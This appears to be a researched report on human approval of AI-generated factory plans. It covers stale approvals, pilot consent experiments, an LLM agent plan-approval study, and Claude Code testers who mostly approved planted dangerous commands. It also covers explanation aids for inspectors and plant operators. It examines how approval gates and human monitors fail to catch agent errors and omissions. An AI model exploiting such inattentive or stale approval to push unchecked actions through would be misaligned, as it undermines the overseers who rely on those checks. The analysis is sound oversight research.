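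The scheduling model, search, checks and agent interface exist, but they are not yet linked to execution, so accepting a plan in APEX does not move any machines. Grumbach and Görlitz propose that an authorised planner release a specific plan version, and that software confirm the factory's state and pass the plan to the system that issues work to the stations. Reports from the shop floor would then update the model. Nobody has tried this approval process in a factory.

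### Releasing a plan and approving the rules

APEX's agent can also change the rules that generate plans, and Grumbach and Görlitz treat approving those rules as a separate decision from approving a plan. In one test, the planner asked for the lowest production cost first and the earliest finish second. The cost fell from 30 units to 12, but the work took 150 minutes instead of 80. A planner might release that plan on a quiet afternoon but not want the same priorities on busy days.

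The effect of a rule can be hard to see in a single plan. In another test, the agent gave job J6 an earlier due time and raised its priority to five, but kept the goal of finishing all the work as early as possible. The total time didn't change, and the lateness score was 12,000 seconds. Dividing that score by the priority gives 2,400 seconds, so J6 finished 40 minutes late, at the end of the plan. A planner who read only "priority raised, finish time unchanged" would probably expect J6 to finish early.

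A coding agent can go further and write new rules. In a separate experiment, GPT-6-astra added an objective that squares each job's lateness. All three versions it submitted passed the team's checks after it repaired earlier errors. With squared lateness, one job four hours late scores 16 and four jobs one hour late score 4 in total, so spreading the delay gives a better score. Without the squaring, both cases score 4. The team also wrote a faulty version that omitted the squaring, and it compiled without errors. Tests caught that mistake, but they can't show whether the company would rather make one customer wait four hours or four customers wait one hour each.

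For rule changes, Grumbach and Görlitz suggest combining technical tests with a review by a production expert, who checks what the rule means and how it affects representative cases. The company would also keep version records and a way to restore the previous rules. It would need to decide which actions the agent may take alone and who may change that permission.

Some commercial software offers this permission as a setting. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* describes a slider in HighByte's Intelligence Hub with manual, AI-assisted and fully autonomous positions. In the assisted position, the AI proposes changes and the operator accepts or rejects each one. HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said of full autonomy, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." HighByte sponsored the article, and its editors used AI tools to help summarise the interviews.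 HighByte's announcement confirms that people review changes before they take effect, but doesn't mention the slider. The AI edits the pipelines that carry factory data and does not command machines.

### A plan approved at eight and wrong by noon

Grumbach and Görlitz cite a manufacturer whose planning software updated once a day and missed changes in between, so employees repeatedly overrode its plans. Their test factory can show how an approval becomes outdated. Each job goes through M1 or M2 and then M3 or M4. The plans below are invented but use the published processing times.

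At 08:00 a planner approves a plan that starts at noon. The plan is based on a 07:45 snapshot in which all four machines are working. At 10:30 machine M3 breaks down, and the repair will last until 13:00.

| | Approved at 08:00 | Same plan, M3 down | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | J1, J5, J6 | J1, J5, J6 | J1, J5, J6 |
| M2 | J4, J2, J3 | J4, J2, J3 | J4, J3, J2 |
| M3 | J1, J5, J3 | J1, J5, J3 from 13:00 | J1, J5 from 13:00 |
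| M4 | J4, J2, J6 | J4, J2, J6 | J4, J3, J2, J6 |
| J3 finished (due 13:30) | 13:15 | 13:50 | 13:00 |
| All finished | 13:15 | 13:50 | 13:30 |

Under the old plan, J3 waits for M3 while M4 has time to spare, and J3 finishes 20 minutes late. The new plan moves J3 to M4, where it finishes half an hour early. J1 is five minutes late under both plans.

APEX's own plan for the same outage passed every check but would finish at 13:35, five minutes later than the new plan in the table. The checker tests whether a plan is valid, and the search had tried only 64 candidates, so a planner should not assume that a valid plan is the best one available.

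The planner made no mistake at 08:00. The approval covered one version of the plan and depended on M3 working, but nothing recorded that condition. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, propose a "freshness contract" in which each approval records the action, the conditions checked, the time of the data, when the approval expires or needs rechecking, and what happens if it expires. A factory should also record the approver's name and role, since someone authorized to release a schedule may not be authorized to change its rules.

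### Expiry, a fresh check and renewed approval

The simplest remedy is to make approvals expire. If the 08:00 approval lapsed at 10:00, someone would have to review the plan again before noon. But if M3 failed at 11:55, only a very short expiry time would help, and planners would then spend the day renewing approvals.

Shraga and colleagues measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated software systems, including a wireless sensor network. The approvers were programs. Between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of the approvals that were right when given were wrong eight simulation steps later. In two of the systems, nearly half of all verdicts, including refusals, had changed after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference, so shortening the expiry time achieves little in systems like these.

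They got better results by estimating each approval's lifetime from how close the system was to its limit and how fast it had recently been changing. For example, if a tank is 10 centimetres short of overflowing and its level has been changing by 1 centimetre a minute, the approval would last ten minutes. The share of approvals that went stale fell to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. In the sensor network, the method kept performance at its original level, while a fixed time limit noticeably reduced it. A sudden change can still make an approval stale before its estimated lifetime ends. M3 breaks without gradual warning, so a schedule also needs a fresh check of the factory's state just before release.

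That check should test only the facts that the plan depends on, such as whether M3 is available and the material for J3 is in stock. It shouldn't cancel the approval over other changes, because something in a factory is always changing. The check also relies on the data pipelines being right. If someone approves an AI's edit that attaches M4's status to M3's name, the check will pass whenever M4 is available, even if M3 has been taken apart.

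Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built such a check for business software. Their system ties an approval to its source, the current state, the plan revision and an expiry time, and lets the software use it only once. Without the single-use limit, if the station system received a plan but its reply got lost, the planning software might send the plan again and the factory would make the order twice. The system also runs database changes provisionally, compares the result with what someone approved, and undoes any mismatch. A factory can undo a change to a schedule record this way, but not a hole already drilled.

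If the check fails, the approval lapses and the planner has to approve a new plan. Telling an LLM agent that M3 is broken isn't enough, because the agent might still follow the old plan and send J1 there. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), an agent that had the revised requirement still took the wrong action from an outdated plan in 15 of 30 workflows run without validation. In a further test, most agents adapted their own actions to fresh inputs, but no task succeeded because a later agent was still reading the old state. The software should therefore withdraw the old version from every station before it releases the new one.

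If M3 breaks down after noon, some jobs will already be running. APEX can keep started work fixed and replan the rest, so the planner only has to approve the jobs that haven't started. The planner could review only the differences, for example that J3 moves to M4 and the last job finishes 15 minutes later. The approval record should name someone else who may sign if the planner who signed at 08:00 has gone home. Until someone signs the new plan, running jobs can finish but no new ones start, provided the waiting parts don't spoil.

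## Two experiments on people approving proposed actions

An approval record can show who released a schedule, when and on what data, but not whether that person would have noticed a mistake in it. To learn that, researchers have to show people known mistakes and count how many they stop. Two experiments did this with systems that wait for a person's agreement. In one, pilots accepted or refused proposals from their aircraft's automation. In the other, members of the public supervised an LLM agent that booked trips and paid bills. Neither included factory staff, but both show how people can miss mistakes in a proposal they have read.

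### Management by consent in the cockpit

Under management by consent, level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this arrangement with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents and responded to a series of clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions about things like route and altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or step in, but the pilots often missed it.

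In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation. The table gives their definitions, with invented factory examples.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, inappropriate | The instruction contradicts another constraint or a regulation | A plan heats an oven above the limit for the material |
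| Goal, impossible | The instruction doesn't fit the current state, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft | A plan drains a tank down to 60 per cent when it is only 40 per cent full |
| Implementation, less | The automation does less than the operator expects | "Clean the tank" drains it but doesn't rinse it |
| Implementation, more | The automation does more than the operator expects | Changing the recipe also resets the alarm limits |
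| Implementation, different | The automation does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | A robot fetches the right part but carries it over a walkway |

The pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot can find a goal conflict by comparing the instruction with the altimeter or the rules. An implementation conflict comes from how the machine carries out a sensible instruction, so reading the instruction more carefully doesn't help.

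### When the automation does more than expected

Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a problem with the flight management computer, which stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, the computer deletes the altitude limits for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which needs a new descent profile. But sometimes the new runway is parallel to the old one, and the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to the old limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, and the aircraft then misses an assigned altitude.

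Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments, but look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works well for checking that a requested change, such as the pilot's new runway, has happened, but it gives them no reason to look for a change that nobody requested.

A factory operator who approves "change to recipe B" will probably check that the screen shows recipe B. If the night shift had tightened the alarm limits because of a faulty valve, and the software also restores the defaults, the operator has no reason to open the alarm page. An approval screen could list every value the plan will change, with the old and new values side by side, and mark the changes nobody asked for. A symbolic rollout could produce much of this list because it already tracks each step's written effects.

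The list would have to be short or well arranged. Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike. The flight computer can also display only a small part of its data at once, so a pilot has to realise that some information matters and then remember which page it is on.

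### Time pressure, automatic loading and trust

The pilots missed more conflicts when they were short of time. Olson cites a review which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to settle on one strategy. Olson's example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew were hurrying after accepting an unexpected straight-in approach. They meant to fly to a point called ROZO but entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise they were far off course. An operator with three minutes to judge a recovery plan for a chemical plant would be under similar pressure.

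Olson reports that pilots also knew less about their current situation when software loaded the clearances for them, and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for example by looking for a fault in the autopilot. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) had also tested whether pilots noticed unacceptable clearances. Olson cites related work by Hahn and Hansman for the more favourable view that automation can free pilots from the details of control and help them better understand the route and its hazards. An approver who no longer enters commands could likewise understand the whole job better but know less about the machine's present state, which they need to know to approve the next step.

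In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation supervised by Sarter, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control made detection worse. Pilots who trust the controller have less reason to question a clearance. In a factory, an operator might approve a plan without checking it closely because a respected engineer requested it, even though the engineer never saw the agent's commands. Low trust in the automation also went with poor detection, which is harder to explain, since one would expect wary pilots to check more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well and so didn't know what to look for.

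More experience didn't consistently help either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests they had forgotten parts of their initial training and hadn't yet gained enough experience to make up for it. A factory that trains people to approve AI plans might therefore need to retrain them some months later, when they appear competent.

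The experiment had only 30 participants. Olson and Sarter also compared graphical and text displays, and they attribute the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback from the automation. Highlighting unrequested changes on the screen could make them easier to see, and factory operators can sometimes watch and listen to the machine. But the pilots had trained on their aircraft and knew how it behaved, whereas an operator may be approving a plan that an LLM wrote a few seconds ago. Every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots met problems far more often than they would on ordinary flights. Factory approvers probably would not notice more unrequested actions than these pilots did, at least from a screen alone.

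### Editing the plan and approving the actions

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested approval with an LLM agent. They analysed data from 248 people, recruited online, who used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm, and carried out the actions in order.

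He and colleagues divided participants into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan before it ran, another had to approve each action, a third did both, and the last did neither. Participants who approved actions saw each one on a card with its parameters. They could let it proceed, give the agent written feedback, or choose a different action and fill in its values themselves. After an action ran, they could have the agent try that step again.

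Three of the six initial plans had a flaw. The trip task's plan was sound, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Built-in problem | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: exchange currency | Plan merges two transactions | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 2: pay a credit card | Plan omits looking up the full card number | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
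| 3: book a TV repair | Plan has an unnecessary last step | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| 4: change alarms | None | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| 5: book flights | None | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| 6: plan a trip | Agent picks the wrong itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Approving actions made a clear difference only on the trip task, where success rose from 6 to 23 per cent. Averaged over the six tasks, approval made almost no difference, because the groups that didn't edit plans did slightly worse with it on four of the other five. Those small drops may be due to chance.

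People who could edit the plans often made good ones worse. On the alarm task, the agent's plan was already correct, but success fell from 95 to 75 per cent in the group that only edited the plan. On the currency task, only editing helped.

### Trust in flawed plans

Before each plan ran, He and colleagues asked the participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Experts had rated three of the plans as fully correct and three as having at least one flaw. Depending on the task and the group, participants trusted the correct plans in 75 to 97 per cent of their answers and distrusted the flawed ones in 3 to 27 per cent.

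A habit of trusting the plans would produce both sets of figures. Someone who trusted every plan would score 0 per cent on the flawed plans, 100 per cent on the sound ones and 50 per cent overall. The four groups averaged 50 or 51 per cent, so they did about as well as if they had approved every plan without checking it.

The measure is a little harsh because a flawed plan can still work. The credit card plan produced the right result in 78 per cent of unsupervised runs, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked unedited. Of the people who could neither edit it nor approve its actions, 89 per cent trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, since they were neatly numbered and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

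Watching each action run didn't make people better at judging the outcome. He and colleagues asked participants about trust again after execution, and their answers matched the actual result in about 65 per cent of cases whether or not they had approved the actions. On the currency task, half of the job had not been done, but 56 per cent of those who approved every action in an unedited plan trusted the outcome, as did 52 per cent of the group that approved nothing.

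Approving actions was more demanding for participants. It affected two of the six workload ratings, effort and how well participants felt they had performed, and lowered their confidence in the execution. Editing plans affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Participants who approved actions were no better at telling good results from bad in this study, so a factory manager could be wrong to take approvers' tiredness and lower confidence as signs that they are being suitably critical.

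### The transaction that nobody could approve

The request in task 1 was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The agent's plan had two main steps, "Log in to user account" and "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with both transactions listed under the second. Because the agent turned each main step into only one action, it logged in and bought the euros but stopped before selling the dollars.

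Participants approving the actions saw cards for the login and the purchase, which were both correct and deserved approval, but no card for the sale. They also couldn't add a step once the plan was running. All 64 people in the group that only approved actions ended with the wrong result.

Fixing the plan required splitting the second step in two before it ran. A tutorial had explained that each main step could contain only one action, and the editing screen had a button for splitting steps. Even so, only about one in eight of the people who could edit got the task right.

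Step approval can stop a wrong action, but it can't reveal a missing one, because the operator sees only the actions the agent proposes. For example, a factory agent might merge "drain the tank" and "rinse the tank" into one step and then send only the drain command. The operator approves it and sees the tank empty, and the next batch goes into a dirty tank. A precondition could catch this if an engineer had specified that filling requires a rinsed tank. Otherwise, the operator has to compare the plan with the request.

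An approval screen could make that comparison easier by listing what the user asked for and showing which step provides each item. For task 1, "Sell 5,000 US dollars" would have had no action beside it. If the LLM that wrote the plan also wrote this list, it might leave the same item out of both, so the list should come from the user's words or from an order form. The screen should also show the actual commands beside the plan's headings. He and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent present its predicted actions while people can still edit the plan.

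### What the approvers caught and what they missed

In the trip task, the error was visible in the proposed action. The agent proposed `select_itinerary(selection=route-1)`, but route 2 was the one that met the request. Without approval, 94 per cent of the runs on the unedited plan failed. Approval raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, so it prevented roughly 18 per cent of the failures.

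So many people probably let the action proceed because the card gave only a label, "route-1". To judge it, a participant had to go back through the itineraries and compare them with a request that included dates, times, seven attractions and a hotel budget. A robot command that names only a shelf, such as A_13, has the same weakness. The operator can confirm that A_13 is a shelf, but not that it holds the right part. A card that said "A_13: white plastic cylinder, last scanned 11:52" would give the operator something to check.

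The repair task had the opposite problem from the currency task. In the run that He and colleagues publish, the agent submitted the same repair request twice. Approval gave people a chance to stop the second request, yet success was 42 per cent with approval and 44 per cent without. Of the 124 people who approved actions, 114 changed at least one. Together they chose an action themselves 445 times and gave feedback 254 times, which is almost one intervention per task. They were willing to intervene, but they often didn't seem to know where it was needed.

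The agent's errors also show that an approval card needs to contain each action's values as well as its name. Of the 717 runs with a fully correct plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result. In about half of these, the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong value, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action. It chose the wrong action in under 3 per cent. An approver who read only the action names would have missed nearly all the wrong values, which on a machine would be temperatures, distances and running times.

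Several features of this study limit how well its results apply to factories. The participants had no special knowledge of the tasks, and no real money was at stake beyond a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result. A machinist who will have to explain a broken spindle has more reason to check a plan closely and knows more about what could go wrong. The study also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was old by 2025. A current model would very probably plan the two transactions separately and choose the right itinerary, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. The finding about omissions depends much less on the model, because approving an agent's remaining actions can't restore a necessary one that it left out.

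### Approving the same kind of request again and again

Participants in He and colleagues' study each approved actions for at most six short tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides figures from much longer use. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presents.

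Most commands are probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure how well people check, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused the command.

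Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like falling attention, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more requests, some of the fall would be due to differences between testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer or a machine operator would.

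The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about one large decision than about many small ones. But a developer may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans developers catch. Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted most plans, including the flawed ones. The developers had the advantage of knowing their own code and what they wanted done. An operator who knows the machine and has requested the job is in a similar position, but a supervisor who approves plans for six production lines from an office may not be.

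Many users also avoided approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Machinists similarly turn off single block for a proven program, but they do so after watching that program run. A factory can use access codes to prevent people from switching off the approval gate, as it can for a robot's mode selector, but this doesn't ensure that people read the requests they approve.

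Another experiment suggests that people retain some judgement when an automated adviser is wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid recommended turning left or right. Participants followed its advice 75 per cent of the time when it was correct, and still followed it 57 per cent of the time when it was wrong. A more transparent version of the aid made no significant difference when the advice was wrong.

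### A 20-step plan

An invented example shows how these catch rates affect a factory plan. Suppose an agent writes 20-step plans, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about 33 per cent of plans contain at least one error.

Now suppose a person approves each step and catches a share *c* of the errors, which someone then corrects. The chance that a step is still wrong when it runs is 0.02 × (1 − *c*), and the chance that the plan runs with at least one error is

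1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − *c*))²⁰

| Errors the approver catches | Chance of an error per step run | Plans that run with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 32% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 28% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 11% |

An approver who catches 70 per cent of the errors cuts the share of faulty plans by two-thirds. One who catches 20 per cent, close to the rate in the trip task, cuts it only from 33 to 28 per cent. One who catches 5 per cent, the rate for Anthropic's testers after 50 requests, makes hardly any difference. Someone who approves each step of 20-step plans reaches 50 requests halfway through the third plan.

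The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, and that the approver's chances of catching each error are independent too. Real errors often come in groups. If the agent has the wrong tool length on record, every cut with that tool will be wrong. Suppose the 20 steps form five groups of four, and each group has a 2 per cent chance of being entirely wrong. Each step is still wrong 2 per cent of the time, but now only about 10 per cent of plans contain an error. The approver also gets four chances to notice it, but these help less than four independent chances would, because someone who doesn't know about the tool length at the first cut probably won't know at the fourth.

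The calculation also assumes that approvers never make a correct step worse, but participants in He and colleagues' study made some correct plans worse. If the approver who catches 20 per cent of errors also spoils 1 per cent of the correct steps, about 41 per cent of plans run with an error, which is more than with no approver. Spoiling one correct step in 245 is enough to cancel the benefit. A factory can avoid much of this by letting the approver accept or refuse a step but not change its values directly. Any correction would go back through the same rule checks and simulation as the original step. A mistaken refusal would then usually cause only a delay.

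Nor does the calculation include missing steps, which would add to the faulty plans at every catch rate in the table.

A better planner can help more than a better approver. If the error rate per step falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, only about 4 per cent of plans contain an error even if nobody checks them, compared with 11 per cent after the best approver in the table has checked the worse planner's plans. But an approver would then see on average only one wrong step in 500, which would give them little reason to stay alert. The remaining errors may also be ones that only a person at the machine could notice, such as a clamp left in the tool's path.

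A factory could measure its own catch rate by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong, as happened to Anthropic's testers, and recording whether the approver refuses it. The gate would have to block the planted command even if the approver accepted it, and engineers should test that block before anyone relies on it. A precise estimate would take time. Even after 50 planted errors, if approvers had caught 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 33 per cent.

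## Experiments on explanations and understanding among industrial operators

If a factory plants errors to test its approvers and they miss most of them, adding explanations to the approval screen is an obvious thing to try. Researchers have tested explanations and other AI support with circuit-board inspectors, trainee plant operators and manufacturing managers. They measured different outcomes, and a gain in one doesn't imply a gain in another. For example, software can improve people's decisions by pointing them to the right place without improving their understanding, and people can trust a system that is wrong.

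No participant in these studies approved a multi-step plan that a machine then carried out, although the trainee operators did something close to it.

### Circuit boards with and without heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers looked at 200 images of printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. Twenty-eight boards had a defect, such as a missing component. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong.

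All the workers also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. About half, chosen at random, saw only the score, and the rest also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the areas of a board the software rates as abnormal. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between them should come from the heatmaps. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

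| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | |

Balanced accuracy gives good and defective boards equal weight:

½ × (good boards approved ÷ all good boards + defective boards rejected ÷ all defective boards)

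Someone who approved every board would be right 86 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. Two workers did approve every board, and Senoner and colleagues excluded them for "obvious misbehavior", along with six who ran out of time. Including the excluded workers didn't change the conclusions. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of heatmaps, but a factory that relies on human approval would very much want to know that some workers approve everything.

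Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, finding about 23 of the 28 defects on average while the AI found 26. Giving these workers the final say therefore lowered inspection quality. Heatmaps brought it back to roughly the AI's level, and nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI.

The figures for overruling the AI come from very few boards. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The percentages are consistent with groups of 22 and 26 workers, so the workers without heatmaps accepted about 15 of 110 wrong predictions, and those with heatmaps about 4 of 130. The difference is large, but it may depend on what was wrong with those five boards. A false alarm is easy to dismiss when the heatmap points to a speck of dust, but the heatmap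 may not mark a defect that the AI missed.

### Why the heatmaps helped

In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for factory workers and by 6.3 for people recruited online who knew nothing about the boards. The researchers had expected explanations to help because experts could compare them with their own knowledge, but if that were the main reason, the difference between the groups should have been larger. The heatmaps probably helped mostly by showing people where to look, since the picture contained everything they needed to judge the board.

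An approval screen for plans could similarly highlight the step in which the tool passes closest to a clamp, or the value that differs most from the last job. This would give the approver something specific to check, which a one-line reason like those at Stuttgart seldom does. But like a simulation, the screen would miss a clamp that the software has no record of.

The team also tested 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. The next table shows both sets of results as overreliance (here, the share of wrong predictions people followed) and underreliance (the share of correct predictions they rejected).

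| Group | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Factory workers, heatmap | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists, score only | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 49.2% | 17.9% |

The heatmaps reduced both kinds of error among the factory workers. The radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI classified 45 of the 50 images correctly, their accuracy rose even though they accepted more of its mistakes. The increase in overreliance may be due to chance, since it is again based on five wrong predictions, but a manager who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice it.

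### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Plant operators have to follow a process that keeps changing, whereas judging a photograph takes seconds and needs no knowledge of what happened before. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They were split into four groups of 23. The first had paper procedures and alarms in no order of priority, the second had prioritised alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI suggestion box.

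Each participant faced three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the operator had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor.

The AI described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) uses a probability model, not an LLM, to detect a fault, project the next ten minutes and pick the actions with the best expected outcome. The model is built from the plant's physical equations. If an action needs an exact setting, another model, trained by trial and error, calculates one. The software shows that setting only if it falls within the range that the probability model recommends. For the failed pressure control, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres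 of nitrogen an hour and the calculated setting was 5.6.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a suggestion box gave the cause of the fault and a shortened procedure. Participants who agreed with the suggestion pressed a button to acknowledge it and then carried out the steps by hand. This is the closest any of the studies came to plan approval, but pressing the button didn't move anything, and a participant could still skip a step afterwards.

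The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggested values as optimal and count departures from them as human error, so their scoring cannot distinguish a justified refusal from a mistake. The AI first attributed the nitrogen fault to a control valve and corrected this about ten seconds later, so anyone who acknowledged the suggestion at once would have agreed to a wrong diagnosis.

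### Faster recovery and lower awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared participants who had the AI with participants who had only the on-screen procedures. The table shows the average time each group took to switch the affected control from automatic to manual.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s |

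The differences were statistically significant for the two tank faults but not for the cooling fault. Part of the gain arose because the AI could report a fault before any alarm sounded. Earlier warning is valuable in a real plant, but it isn't evidence that the participants reasoned better.

In Amazu and colleagues' comparison, the AI group also had better "overall performance" on the tank faults. That rating is mostly another measure of speed, because it depends on recovery time, with the fastest quarter of participants counted as optimal. The share of participants who failed to recover the plant didn't differ significantly between the groups for any fault. During the alarm flood, when an operator would most want help, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

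For the cooling fault, Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a "response time" of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it, and treat lower times as better. But Amazu and colleagues define response time for this fault as how long an operator kept the reactor from overheating, so longer is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, the AI group did slightly worse, though again the difference wasn't significant.

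The effect on workload was small. Participants rated six aspects of it, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI, and the overall score was about the same in both groups. Mietkiewicz and colleagues base their claim that the AI reduces workload on the frustration ratings and a slightly lower heart rate.

They also measured situation awareness, knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. The groups didn't differ when participants rated their own awareness after each fault, but the AI group scored significantly lower on questions asked during the fault. Its scores were lower on monitoring and intervention, with no clear difference on planning. Participants who had lost some awareness of the plant apparently didn't notice, so a factory that asked its operators whether they felt in control would have missed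 the problem.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the participants relied too much on the AI. Working through the full procedure takes longer, but it may teach an operator more about the situation. The experiment didn't test this explanation, although it fits the finding that the AI group opened fewer procedures during the pressure fault. The researchers recommend using the AI when time is short and the ordinary procedures when it isn't. They also note that two earlier evaluations of support systems for nuclear operators found good results for speed or errors but didn't measure awareness.

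In a paper from the same project, Abbas and colleagues report the opposite result, that awareness rose with the AI. They appear to have analysed the same two groups, but they averaged each person's results over the three faults. The answers to live questions seem the better guide, because they depend on what people knew about the plant rather than how well informed they felt.

Abbas and colleagues also propose an extension that would add real approval to the control room. Software would use the alarms and the operator's clicks to predict whether the operator was about to fail, and could then ask permission to automate the recovery. The request would arrive when the operator was least able to judge it. It might be safer to ask a colleague or supervisor, if one is available and has been following the fault.

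### A chatbot and a dashboard

Approvers may also want to ask questions about the factory before they decide. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot based on GPT-4o with a dashboard of tables and charts, both giving access to the same machine data. The 134 participants were managers in manufacturing and related industries, recruited online. Each used one interface for three increasingly complex tasks. The table gives their average accuracy.

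| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Least complex | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Most complex | 47.0% | 50.2% |

The chatbot had a clear advantage only on the least complex task. The average scores across all three tasks were 75.6 and 73.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot was also faster on the less demanding tasks, but not reliably faster overall.

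Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload on every task, including the most complex one, where they were no more accurate than the dashboard users. An approver who asks a chatbot whether a plan looks unusual could likewise find the check easier without catching more errors. The tasks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the pattern. A current model would very probably score better on the most complex task than GPT-4o did.

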